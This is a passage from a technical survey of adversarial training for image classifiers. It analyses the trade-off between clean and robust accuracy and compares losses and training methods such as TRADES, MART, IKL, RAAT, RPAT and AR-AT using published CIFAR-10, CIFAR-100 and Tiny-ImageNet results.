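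Their bound starts from the set $\mathcal{E}$ of images that a classifier gets wrong. An attacker succeeds on every image within $\varepsilon$ of that set, so robust error is the share of images in the enlarged set $\mathcal{E}_\varepsilon$. The highest possible robust accuracy is then

$$1 - \inf_{\mathcal{E}}\, \mu(\mathcal{E}_\varepsilon) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mu(\mathcal{E}) \ge \alpha \ \text{ and } \ \mathrm{LU}(\mathcal{E}) \ge \gamma$$

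where $\mu$ is the share of images in a set, $\alpha$ is a minimum rate of clean errors, and $\gamma$ is a minimum for LU, the average label uncertainty of those errors. Earlier bounds left out the second condition. The set with the smallest enlargement could then lie far from any class border, among images that no sensible classifier would get wrong. With the condition in place the estimated ceiling for CIFAR-10 is much lower. Zhang and Evans justify the condition by showing that leading classifiers do make their errors on images with unusually high label uncertainty. But they also set $\gamma$ to match those errors, so the ceiling applies to classifiers that err roughly as today's do.

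This bound on robust accuracy does not imply a trade-off, because reducing the clean error rate $\alpha$ never lowers it. Ambiguous images limit both clean and robust accuracy.

### What the proofs predict

The explanations lead to different expectations about the clean gap, the difference in clean accuracy between a robust classifier and a standard one trained on the same images.

| Explanation | Clean gap as training data grow | Other signs to look for |
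|---|---|---|
| Classes overlap within the budget | Levels off above zero | Clean accuracy recovers mainly when the budget shrinks |
| Classes are separated, but training generalises poorly | Can close with better methods | Remedies for overfitting raise clean and robust accuracy together |
| Robust learning needs more examples | No prediction | Robust accuracy keeps rising after clean accuracy has levelled off |
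| Fitting attacked copies distorts the broad pattern | Shrinks towards zero | Images labelled by a standard classifier raise both accuracies |
| Some images have no certain label | No prediction | Errors gather on images that people label differently |

Measurements disagree on whether more training data widens or narrows the gap in clean accuracy between robust and standard networks, and each group's results fit its own theory. Tsipras and colleagues trained on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. With few images, adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, but the robust networks fell behind the standard ones as the training set grew. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap shrank as they trained on more of CIFAR-10.

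The two sets of measurements could both be right. Raghunathan and colleagues describe concurrent work by Min and colleagues, who proved for a simple model that when the attacker is weak, the gap first grows and then shrinks to zero as training data increases. When the attacker is strong enough to change the true answer, the gap remains even with infinite data. The measurements may cover different parts of the same curve, and CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are too few to show where it ends.

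Experiments with hundreds of thousands or millions of extra images are a better test, provided that the standard classifier gets the same images. If the gap in clean accuracy keeps narrowing at a fixed perturbation budget, a shortage of data is the better explanation. If the gap stops narrowing at a few points, the remaining errors should help identify the cause. They should fall on images that people disagree about if the cause is ambiguity. Errors on images that people label easily and unanimously would suggest that the standard classifier was using cues that the attacker can reverse.

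## Training experiments with surrogate losses

Changing the loss is the least resource-intensive way to look for a better trade-off, because it needs no new images or larger network. Plain adversarial training uses cross-entropy on the attacked image as its surrogate for the error rate. Many proposed replacements build on TRADES, whose loss has a separate term for clean accuracy.

### From robust error to the TRADES loss

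Zhang and colleagues derived TRADES for binary classification, where the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and the network outputs a single score $f(x)$ whose sign gives the predicted label. They started by splitting robust error into clean error and boundary error, which is the share of images that the network labels correctly but an attacker can push across the decision boundary.

Training cannot minimise either part directly, so each needs a smooth upper bound. For clean error, Zhang and colleagues used a standard loss $\phi(y f(x))$, where $\phi$ falls as its argument grows, such as the logistic loss $\phi(\alpha) = \log_2(1+e^{-\alpha})$. An older theorem on ordinary classification guarantees that a network with close to the lowest possible average loss also has close to the lowest possible clean error.

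For boundary error, suppose the attacked image $x'$ lies across the boundary from $x$. The scores $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ then have opposite signs, so their product is at most zero and $\phi$ of that product is at least $\phi(0)$, which is 1 for the logistic loss. Every image that counts towards the boundary error therefore adds at least 1 to the total of $\phi(f(x)f(x')/\lambda)$, whatever positive value $\lambda$ has, and no image adds less than 0. The average of this quantity over the worst permitted $x'$ cannot be smaller than the boundary error. Together, the two bounds give

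$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_{\text{nat}} \le \psi^{-1}\left(\mathcal{R}_\phi(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_\phi\right) + \mathbb{E}\max_{x'} \phi\left(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f)$ is the robust error, $\mathcal{R}_\phi(f)$ is the average loss on clean images, and the starred quantities are the smallest clean error and the smallest average loss that any classifier can reach. The function $\psi$ depends on $\phi$. For the hinge loss, $\max(1-\alpha, 0)$, it is $\psi(\theta)=\theta$.

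The loss used in training is looser than the theorem. Zhang and colleagues left out $\psi^{-1}$, moved $\lambda$ outside the second term, and replaced $\phi$ with a multi-class loss such as cross-entropy. In the form now common, $\beta = 1/\lambda$ and $p(x)$ is the network's list of class probabilities. TRADES then minimises the average of

$$\mathrm{CE}(p(x), y) + \beta \max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\left(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\right)$$

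The first term is the cross-entropy on the clean image. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence $\sum_k p_k \log(p_k/q_k)$ between the clean probabilities $p$ and the attacked probabilities $q$, which is zero when $p$ and $q$ are equal. PGD searches for the $x'$ with the largest divergence. It cannot start at $x$, where the divergence and its gradient are both zero, so the algorithm first adds a little random noise.

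Two images show how TRADES differs from plain adversarial training. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class of image A a probability of 90% before the attack and 60% after it, and the correct class of image B 60% before and 55% after. Plain adversarial training uses only the attacked probabilities, so the loss is higher for B (0.60) than for A (0.51). TRADES with $\beta = 6$ gives A a loss of 1.46 and B a loss of 0.54, because the attack changed the prediction for A much more. The divergence is also zero for a network that gives every image the same probabilities, so a very high $\beta$ favours a classifier that ignores its input. In the interval example from the proofs, the solution approaches the perfectly accurate classifier as $\beta$ approaches zero and the constant classifier as $\beta$ grows without limit.

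Zhang and colleagues checked the bound by training a small network to tell ones from threes in MNIST. The two sides of the inequality differed by only 0.006 to 0.007, and they took this to confirm that the bound is tight. But the robust error, measured with 20 steps of PGD, was about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the error.

### What β does

The weight $\beta$ controls the tradeoff between clean accuracy and stability. Zhang and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with ten values of $\beta$, at a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). Six of those values illustrate this tradeoff.

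| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As $\beta$ rises, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raised robust accuracy by 18.2, while raising it from 3 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points and raised robust accuracy by only 1.0. On MNIST, which is much easier, the same range of $\beta$ lowered clean accuracy only from 99.41% to 99.16% and raised robust accuracy under a 40-step attack from 91.09% to 95.65%.

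A sweep like this moves a classifier along the frontier, much as changing the training budget does. Showing that TRADES moves the frontier itself requires a comparison with another loss. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison on a larger network, a 34-layer WideResNet. With $\beta = 1$, TRADES reached 88.64% clean accuracy and 49.14% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for the method of Mądry and colleagues. With $\beta = 6$, TRADES reached 84.92% and 56.61%.

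At $\beta = 1$, TRADES improves on the baseline in both measures, but the baseline is uncertain. In a separate test in the same paper, the same architecture trained with the same plain method reaches 85.49% clean accuracy, almost two points lower than in the main comparison. This gap is larger than the clean accuracy gain credited to TRADES. The comparison also predates AutoAttack.

The same experiments show that the stability term needs a worst-case search. An earlier method that used random noise in place of an attack had 94.64% clean accuracy but only 0.15% accuracy under PGD-20. Another, which penalised the gradient of the loss, had 95.34% clean accuracy and 0% under PGD-20.

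### When a low loss means a low error

Minimising a surrogate loss is useful only if it also lowers the error rate. A surrogate is consistent if every sequence of classifiers whose average surrogate loss approaches its minimum also has an error rate that approaches its minimum. Calibration is the same requirement at a single input, given the probability of each class there. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, explain that the two properties are equivalent in ordinary classification. A convex loss (one whose graph never curves downward) has both properties if it slopes downward at a score of zero, as the logistic loss does.

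This equivalence fails for robust error, because whether an attack succeeds at one image depends on the network's predictions on all the images around it. Calibration is still necessary for consistency but no longer sufficient, and no convex loss is calibrated for robust error in general.

The trouble arises where both classes are equally likely. For any convex $\phi$,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\phi(\alpha) + \tfrac{1}{2}\phi(-\alpha) \ge \phi(0)$$

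so a score of zero is already as good as any other. A network can then approach the lowest possible loss with scores that are tiny everywhere but differ in sign from place to place, and an attacker needs only a small step to change the answer.

Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, describes an extreme case in which both classes are spread evenly over the same ball of radius $\varepsilon$. Suppose the network's score is 0.01 everywhere except at the centre, where it is −0.01. Every point in the ball is within $\varepsilon$ of both the centre and points with a positive score, so the attacker can always produce the wrong answer. Robust error is therefore 100%, compared with 50% for a constant classifier. The network's attacked logistic loss, in natural logarithms, is 0.698, only slightly above 0.693, the lowest any classifier can achieve.

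Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, proved that no convex loss is calibrated for linear classifiers. To illustrate the possible effect on the trade-off, they fitted two linear classifiers to a small two-dimensional dataset, one with a convex hinge loss and the other with a non-convex ramp loss that they had shown to be calibrated. The hinge classifier made fewer errors on clean points, but 10.4% of the points were close enough to its boundary for an attack to move them across, compared with 1.2% for the ramp classifier.

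Bao and colleagues later rewrote their paper because it had used the wrong definition of calibration. They also withdrew a statement that calibration always implies consistency, to which *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) had given a counterexample. The main results still held after the correction. *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) extended the negative result to neural networks and to a weaker notion of calibration. Meunier and colleagues objected that these earlier papers count a score of exactly zero as wrong for both classes. Under that rule, even ordinary classification has no consistent convex loss, which contradicts the standard theory. Meunier and colleagues used a definition that avoids this problem and reached the same negative conclusion about robust error.

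Their remedy is to shift a non-convex loss sideways:

$$\phi(\alpha) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\alpha - \tau}}, \qquad \tau > 0$$

With $\tau = 1$, a score of zero has a loss of 0.73. If both classes are equally likely, a very confident score in either direction has an average loss of only 0.5, so the network gets a lower loss from a confident score than from one near the boundary. Without the shift, the average is 0.5 at every score and the loss is not calibrated. Meunier and colleagues could prove only that the shifted loss is calibrated. According to Frank, later work with Niles-Weed showed that such losses are also consistent.

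These results matter less for photographs than they seem to. Meunier and colleagues also proved that if some classifier has zero robust error, any loss that is calibrated for ordinary classification is consistent for robust error. That condition holds when the classes are far enough apart, and Yang and colleagues' measurements show that they are in the common image datasets. Consistency follows in this case because every successful attack leaves a loss of at least $\phi(0)$, which is 0.693 for the logistic loss. An average attacked loss of 0.1 therefore guarantees a robust error of at most 14.4%.

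Convex losses can also work when some labels are uncertain. Bao and colleagues found that they can be calibrated for linear classifiers if no input has nearly equally likely classes. Frank's condition for smoothly distributed data requires that inputs with exactly equal class probabilities have total probability zero under some optimal attack. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) points out that the known counterexample to consistency is a single, atypical distribution.

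These theorems all assume two classes and unlimited data, and many allow any function as the classifier. Real networks train on limited data, and their results suggest a different bottleneck. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network withstood PGD on most of its training images but on fewer than half of the test images. Cross-entropy had lowered robust error on the training images, and most of the remaining error came from poor generalisation, which a calibrated loss would not fix by itself.

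TRADES has a separate theoretical gap, because its theorem bounds the difference between robust error and the best possible clean error. If the classes overlap within the perturbation budget, no classifier can bring that difference to zero, and the theorem does not show that the classifier with the lowest TRADES loss is the most robust. The case for any of these losses therefore depends on experiments.

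### TRADES and MART against plain adversarial training

MART, which *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (2020) introduced, starts from the observation that TRADES treats all images alike, including those the network already gets wrong. Its loss is

$$-\log p_y(x') - \log\left(1 - \max_{k \ne y} p_k(x')\right) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\right)\left(1 - p_y(x)\right)$$

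where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. The first term is the cross-entropy on the attacked image, and the second penalises a high probability for the strongest wrong class. The last factor weights the stability term by how unsure the network is about the clean image. An image whose correct class has a probability of 90% gets a weight of 0.1, while one at 20% gets 0.8. Unlike TRADES, MART has no term for accuracy on the clean image alone.

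Wang and colleagues retrained all three methods on the same code and averaged three runs of each. These are their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255.

| Network | Loss | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD-10 | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Plain adversarial training | 82.92% | 51.81% | 46.74% |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 79.67% | 52.14% | 47.62% |
| ResNet-18 | MART | 77.93% | 53.61% | 46.70% |
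| WideResNet-28-10 | Plain adversarial training | 87.49% | 55.81% | 50.96% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | TRADES | 85.35% | 57.15% | 51.88% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | MART | 82.78% | 58.47% | 50.89% |

On the small network, MART lowers clean accuracy by five points and does not improve accuracy under AutoAttack. It beats plain adversarial training by 1.8 points under PGD-10 but by only 0.15 under C&W, which optimizes the difference between class scores instead of the cross-entropy. Much of MART's apparent robustness is therefore specific to attacks that optimize the cross-entropy, consistent with the ten-point drop Gowal and colleagues saw in their large MART network under stronger attacks.

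TRADES gains 0.88 points under AutoAttack and loses 3.25 clean points. Raising the training budget loses less clean accuracy for a similar robust gain. When Gowal and colleagues trained the plain method at 9.6/255 instead of 8/255, it gained 1.0 robust point and lost 1.25 clean points, though on a different network and under a different mixture of attacks. However, the table has only one row for TRADES on each network, and the earlier sweep shows that a lower $\beta$ can recover several points of clean accuracy. An experimenter would have to sweep both losses to show that one has a worse frontier than the other.

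The ranking of the losses also changes with the dataset, so a result from CIFAR-10 alone is weak grounds for choosing a loss for another problem. On CIFAR-100 with the small network, TRADES has lower accuracy than plain adversarial training both on clean images (55.39% against 56.56%) and under AutoAttack (24.51% against 25.02%). On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, the larger network has higher clean accuracy with TRADES than with plain adversarial training (51.14% against 47.79%) and almost the same accuracy under AutoAttack (20.02% against 20.00%). MART has the highest AutoAttack accuracy of the three on Tiny-ImageNet, 21.07%, but the lowest clean accuracy, 45.57%.

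### Redefining robust error

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, argued that part of the trade-off comes from the target of training. The usual robust error requires the network to give the attacked image $x'$ the same class probabilities as the original image $x$. If the true probabilities change between $x$ and $x'$, even a perfect model of the data fails this test. Their alternative, SCORE (for "self-consistent robust error"), compares the network with the truth at the attacked image itself:

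$$\mathbb{E}_x \max_{x'} D\left(p(\cdot\,|\,x'),\, p_\theta(\cdot\,|\,x')\right)$$

Here $p$ is the true distribution of labels, $p_\theta$ is the network's prediction, and $D$ measures how far apart they are. A network that matches $p$ everywhere has zero error, so the most accurate network is also the most robust. In the interval example, the robust error of the classifier that follows the alternating pattern exactly drops from 100% to 0%.

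Nobody knows the true label probabilities at an attacked image, so the definition cannot serve directly as a training loss. If $D$ obeys the triangle inequality, though,

$$D\left(p(x'), p_\theta(x')\right) \le D\left(p(x'), p(x)\right) + D\left(p(x), p_\theta(x')\right)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the network. The second is the usual comparison with the label of the original image, so minimising it also limits the new error. The Kullback-Leibler divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so Pang and colleagues replaced it with a distance between the two lists of probabilities. This is the practical change that SCORE makes to a TRADES-style loss.

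The new definition differs from the old one only where the true label probabilities change within the perturbation budget. Standard benchmarks are based on the assumption that they do not, and in AutoAttack evaluations a prediction is still wrong if it differs from the original image's label. Any gain from SCORE on CIFAR-10 therefore has to come mainly from the change of distance measure. Ambiguous images are the most likely exception, since a small alteration could change the relative probabilities of two plausible labels.

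### IKL, with and without generated images

Cui, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, kept the divergence and showed that it has the same gradients as the sum of two simpler losses. The first is a cross-entropy in which the probabilities from one prediction serve as soft labels for the other. The second is a weighted squared error between the two predictions' class scores.

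This decomposition suggested two changes, which together make up the Improved Kullback-Leibler (IKL) loss. First, IKL keeps the squared-error part active throughout training. That part can otherwise stop contributing when gradients flow through only one of the two predictions, as happens when one network learns from another's outputs. Second, IKL adds information averaged over each class, so that the loss depends less on the peculiarities of single images. A follow-up paper, *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, adds a smoother weighting to help training converge for classes with very high predicted scores.

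*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) lists IKL beside its baselines on CIFAR-10. The last column gives accuracy against a different type of attack, which limits the overall (Euclidean) size of the change to 0.5 instead of limiting the change to each colour value.

| Training data and network | Loss | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, Euclidean 0.5 |
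|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only, WideResNet-34-10 | Baseline | 84.62% | 55.27% | 62.28% |
| CIFAR-10 only, WideResNet-34-10 | IKL | 85.31% | 57.15% | 61.86% |
| With 20 million generated images, WideResNet-28-10 | Baseline | 92.44% | 67.31% | 70.25% |
| With 20 million generated images, WideResNet-28-10 | IKL | 92.16% | 67.75% | 69.61% |

Without generated images, IKL raises clean accuracy by 0.69 points and accuracy under the usual AutoAttack by 1.88. This is the best result from changing the loss in these comparisons, since neither accuracy falls. With 20 million generated images, IKL raises robust accuracy by only 0.44 points and lowers clean accuracy by 0.28. This pattern would occur if IKL mainly helped a network generalise from few images, because a network trained on millions of extra images needs less of that help.

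The size of the gains is still uncertain. Huang and colleagues took their baseline results from the original papers or from released networks instead of retraining the baselines. Both changes in clean accuracy are within the spread that Gowal and colleagues found between runs of one unchanged method, so they could be chance. The 1.88-point gain in robust accuracy is too large for that explanation. Accuracy under the Euclidean attack falls by 0.42 and 0.64 points in the two comparisons, so the added robustness may not extend beyond the kind of attack used in training.

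### Training settings that rival the loss

Many gains credited to a loss are no larger than the effect of ordinary training settings. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) compared the settings used by dozens of published methods and found them highly inconsistent. Slightly changing the weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights a little at every step to discourage overfitting, could lower robust accuracy by more than seven points. By contrast, the three losses in Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison differ by less than one point under AutoAttack on each network.

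The choice of when to stop training matters because of robust overfitting. Huang and colleagues describe this as a fall in robust accuracy on test images partway through training, while the training loss keeps improving and clean accuracy stays stable. If an experimenter keeps the best version of a model trained with a new loss but runs the baseline to the end, the new loss will seem to add robustness without lowering clean accuracy, even if it does nothing. Pang, Yang and colleagues noted that most proposed improvements to adversarial training helped less than stopping the original method early.

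Choosing the best version of a network can also introduce bias. Wang and colleagues kept the version of each network that scored highest under PGD-10, and MART ranks very differently under that attack than under AutoAttack. Differences of a few tenths of a point might change under a different selection rule.

Longer training can also help if the network has enough data to avoid overfitting. Huang and colleagues list results for a WideResNet-28-10 trained with one million generated images for 400 and for 800 epochs. Doubling the number of epochs raised clean accuracy from 91.12% to 91.43% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 63.35% to 63.96%. The 0.61-point gain under AutoAttack is larger than the 0.44 points that IKL adds with 20 million images. An experimenter who trains a new loss for longer than its baseline could therefore mistake the benefit of longer training for a benefit of the loss.

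Settings matter even more for single-step training, which saves time by attacking each image with one large step instead of about ten small ones. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes runs in which accuracy under PGD falls to nearly 0% within a few epochs, while accuracy under the single-step attack rises, sometimes above clean accuracy. Several published remedies work only after tuning for each dataset and network, and the time spent tuning offsets the time saved.

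Recent high-scoring recipes differ from earlier ones far more in their data, networks and training length than in their loss. Huang and colleagues still use TRADES, with $\beta = 5$ on CIFAR and $\beta = 10$ on ImageNet. Their CIFAR experiments also use weight averaging and up to 50 million generated images. Gowal and colleagues' results give some support to using TRADES, since a larger training budget closed less of the gap between plain adversarial training and TRADES when both had extra images than it did without them.

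## Training experiments with weaker perturbations and separated training signals

Plain adversarial training attacks every image with the full perturbation budget and trains the network to respond as it would to the unattacked image. Losses such as TRADES and MART adjust how heavily training penalises the network when it fails. Other methods change the training task. Some weaken the attack on certain images, or let the network's output change under attack as long as the predicted label stays correct. Others keep clean and attacked images from interfering with each other inside the network.

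### Gentler attacks

A theoretical reason to weaken the attack is that, in one of the models behind the proofs, training on images whose signal is smaller than the perturbation budget lowers accuracy on the other images. Max-margin adversarial training (MMA, 2020) therefore gives each image its own budget. It estimates the image's margin, or distance from the decision boundary, and trains the network to widen it. If the network already misclassifies an image, MMA trains on the unperturbed version.

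Friendly adversarial training, or FAT (2020), uses a milder attack, looking for the permitted change with the lowest loss that still causes a mistake. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, trace FAT to the idea that worst-case training makes networks too conservative. Suppose that in a two-class problem one permitted change cuts the probability of the correct class to 10% and another cuts it to 49%. Both fool the network, but plain adversarial training uses the first, with a loss of 2.30, while FAT uses the second, with a loss of 0.71.

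HAT (Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2022) adds artificial "helper" examples to the training data to reduce margins that adversarial training has made larger than necessary.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, collected published CIFAR-10 results for all three methods on an 18-layer ResNet. FAT has 87.97% clean accuracy and 43.90% under AutoAttack, MMA has 85.50% and 37.20%, and HAT has 84.90% and 49.08%. Their plain baseline has 82.92% and 46.74%. Halving the training budget in Hou and Liu's experiment added 4.4 clean points and removed 4.5 points under AutoAttack. MMA looks worse than training at a lower budget, since it gains 2.6 clean points over the baseline and loses 9.5 robust points. FAT looks somewhat better than training at a lower budget, with 5.1 clean points gained and 2.8 robust points lost.

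HAT has higher clean and robust accuracy than the baseline, but its figures come from its own paper, not from a matched run. On CIFAR-100, however, Wang and colleagues report in *Robust Alignment* that HAT has higher clean accuracy than their plain baseline (59.19% against 56.56%) but lower robust accuracy (23.75% against 25.02%).

Redgrave and Czajka's method, SIP-AT, attacks each training image as usual but sets the perturbation to zero at the pixels that matter most for recognising the object, so the network can still learn fragile but useful details there. The map of these pixels can come from a person or from a trained network. In the automatic version, it contains the smallest set of colour values that together account for at least half of the total size of the network's gradient. An earlier method, PART, instead reduces the perturbation budget for the pixels that matter least.

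Redgrave and Czajka report that SIP-AT raises clean accuracy and maintains or improves robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with the largest improvements at small test budgets. Plain training with a weaker attack also did well at small test budgets in Hou and Liu's results, so a plain baseline trained at a lower budget would be the right comparison for SIP-AT.

### Images near the boundary

Researchers disagree about how to treat images that the network barely classifies correctly. GAIRAT and MAIL give them more weight in training, while MMA and HAT weaken the attack on them or shrink the margin. Wang and colleagues tested how much these images matter before designing their own method, RAAT (Robust Alignment Adversarial Training).

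Wang and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. They defined boundary images as those the network labels correctly but misclassifies under an attack of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual budget. Reducing the training perturbation on these images to 0.8/255 or zero barely changed robust accuracy, and a suitable perturbation improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on all the other images instead greatly reduced robustness. They concluded that full-strength attacks on boundary images contribute little to robustness and only complicate the network's decision boundary.

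The size of the two groups may explain much of this contrast. In the 2024 *New Paradigm* paper, the plain baseline drops from 82.92% clean accuracy to 71.43% under AutoAttack at 2/255. So fewer than 12% of test images are classified correctly but vulnerable at that budget, and the share at 0.8/255 must be smaller. The boundary group is probably a small minority in a finished network, although it would be larger early in training. Weakening the attack on a few images should reduce robustness less than weakening it on most of them. The finding is still useful in practice because it identifies images on which a strong attack can be dropped with almost no loss of robustness.

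RAAT first attacks each image with a tenth of the full perturbation budget. If the network misclassifies the result, RAAT trains on that weak attack instead of the full-strength one. As the loss is written, this also applies to most images that the network misclassifies without any attack.

RAAT also adds an interpolation term. It makes two randomly cropped and flipped copies of each image, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and attacks both to get $x_1'$ and $x_2'$. It then blends the attacked copies with a random weight $m$ and penalises

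$$\mathrm{JS}\left(p(m x_1' + (1-m)x_2'),\; m\,p(x_1) + (1-m)\,p(x_2)\right)$$

where $p$ is the network's list of class probabilities and JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the Kullback-Leibler divergence in TRADES. If the network gives "cat" 90% on one clean copy and 70% on the other, it should give 80% on an even blend of the attacked copies. The term applies only to images that the network classifies correctly.

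Wang and colleagues justify the term by proving that it smooths the network's response to small changes, but the proof assumes a perturbation budget that shrinks to zero. When $m$ is 1, the term compares the network's outputs on the same copy before and after the attack, which is essentially the stability term of TRADES. RAAT draws $m$ from a distribution that slightly favours values near 0 and 1, so part of any gain may come from this TRADES-like comparison.

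On CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer ResNet, RAAT reaches 83.69% clean accuracy and 47.94% under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs. Plain adversarial training with the same code reaches 82.92% and 46.74%, so RAAT gains 0.77 and 1.20 points. Under PGD-10, a weaker attack, the gain is 2.74 points. On a larger WideResNet, the clean gain shrinks to 0.05 points and the AutoAttack gain to 0.80.

Consistency-AT (Cons-AT) is a closer competitor. Like RAAT, it attacks two copies of each image and trains the network to give them similar predictions. RAAT's clean accuracy is only 0.27 points higher and its robust accuracy only 0.22 points higher. The standard deviations over three runs are 0.21 to 0.27 points, so the experiment does not show a clear difference between the two methods. Most of RAAT's advantage over plain training may come from using two attacked copies per image, which also takes more computation.

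### Outputs that change gradually

*Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) introduced RPAT, which came a year before RAAT and applies the idea of a gradual response more directly. Wang and Liu measured how far an attack moves the class scores of an adversarially trained network. The scores moved less on images where the attack succeeded than on images the network defended, the opposite of what they expected. They concluded that adversarial training already keeps the scores too stable on the images it fails to protect, and that the attacks succeed because the decision boundary is in the wrong place.

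An image whose two highest scores are almost equal needs only a small shift to change class, so small shifts among successful attacks may instead mean that those images started close to the boundary. The measurement does not show that learning to resist the attack has pushed the boundary towards them.

RPAT keeps the usual cross-entropy on the attacked image and adds a penalty on the scores $z$ at a point between the clean image $x$ and the attacked image $x'$. With $\tilde{x} = x + \alpha(x'-x)$, the penalty is the mean squared difference between

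$$\frac{z(\tilde{x}) - z(x)}{\alpha} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{z(x') - z(\tilde{x})}{1-\alpha}$$

These are the rates at which the scores change before and after the intermediate point. The scores may change under attack, but they should change at a steady rate. By default, $\alpha$ is ½, so if the attack lowers the score for "cat" from 4 to 1, the score halfway along should be 2.5.

Wang and Liu's results on the 18-layer ResNet can be compared with RAAT's because both sets of experiments used the same code base and baselines.

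| Training method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 82.92% | 46.74% | 56.56% | 25.02% |
| Cons-AT | 83.42% | 47.72% | 58.53% | 25.39% |
| RAAT | 83.69% | 47.94% | 58.53% | 25.65% |
| Plain with RPAT | 83.20% | 48.00% | 58.22% | 24.88% |
| Cons-AT with RPAT | 84.12% | 48.98% | 60.33% | 26.31% |

Cons-AT with RPAT has the best result in every column, ahead of the newer RAAT. Compared with plain training, it gains 1.20 points of clean accuracy and 2.24 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 3.42 and 1.77 points on Tiny-ImageNet.

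RPAT does not help every loss. Added to TRADES on CIFAR-10, it raises clean accuracy by 0.35 points and lowers accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.15. Added to MART, it lowers clean accuracy by 2.49 points and raises robust accuracy by 0.33. TRADES and MART already contain a term that discourages the output from changing under attack, which may work against RPAT's term, which encourages the output to change steadily.

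### Separate normalisation for clean and attacked images

Many methods train on the clean and the attacked version of each image together. In *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024) looked for where the two versions interfere with each other. They began with a simple loss that has a cross-entropy term for each version and a third term for the distance between the network's internal representations of them, $z$ (clean) and $z'$ (attacked).

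During training, the gradient of the distance term had almost no alignment with the gradient of the classification terms, and for more than 40% of the network's parameters the two pointed in opposite directions. Waseda and colleagues traced this to the fact that the distance term can shrink in two ways:

$$\mathrm{Dist}(z', z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\mathrm{Dist}(z', \mathrm{sg}(z)) + \mathrm{Dist}(\mathrm{sg}(z'), z)\right]$$

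The notation sg ("stop-gradient") means that training treats the quantity it is applied to as a constant. The first part moves the attacked representation towards the clean one, which is useful. The second moves the clean representation towards one that the attack has corrupted. The paper's method, AR-AT, keeps only the first part.

The other source of interference is batch normalisation, a step in many layers that rescales signals by their mean and variance over the current batch. Clean and attacked images produce different means and variances, so statistics from a mixed batch fit neither. AR-AT gives each kind of image its own normalisation layers and shares all the other weights. Xie and Yuille (2019) used this idea earlier for adversarial training at scale, and AdvProp (2020) used it to improve ordinary image recognition by training on attacked images. Both methods must use the right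 set of layers for each test image to get the best clean and robust accuracy. AR-AT avoids this choice by using the layers for attacked images on every test image.

Waseda and colleagues tested the two changes separately. The last column gives the similarity between the gradients of the distance term and the classification terms, where 1 means the gradients point the same way.

| CIFAR-10, 18-layer ResNet | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Gradient similarity |
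|---|---|---|---|
| Simple loss | 82.93% | 46.50% | 0.06 |
| With stop-gradient | 82.47% | 45.21% | 0.68 |
| With separate normalisation | 84.35% | 47.96% | 0.14 |
| With both | 85.51% | 49.30% | 0.59 |

Removing only the gradient conflict, using stop-gradient, lowers both clean and robust accuracy. Separate normalisation alone improves both, including on the larger network and on CIFAR-100. Conflicting gradients therefore do not fully explain the trade-off. Waseda and colleagues suggest that stop-gradient weakens the constraint that keeps the two representations similar, which worsens the mismatch in batch statistics unless separate normalisation removes it.

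Adding a small network that predicts the clean representation from the attacked one raises clean accuracy further, from 85.51% to 87.23%, without changing accuracy under AutoAttack. The full method also reweights its two cross-entropy terms during training. If the classifier labelled 80% of clean training images correctly in the previous epoch, attacked images get a weight of 0.8 and clean images 0.2.

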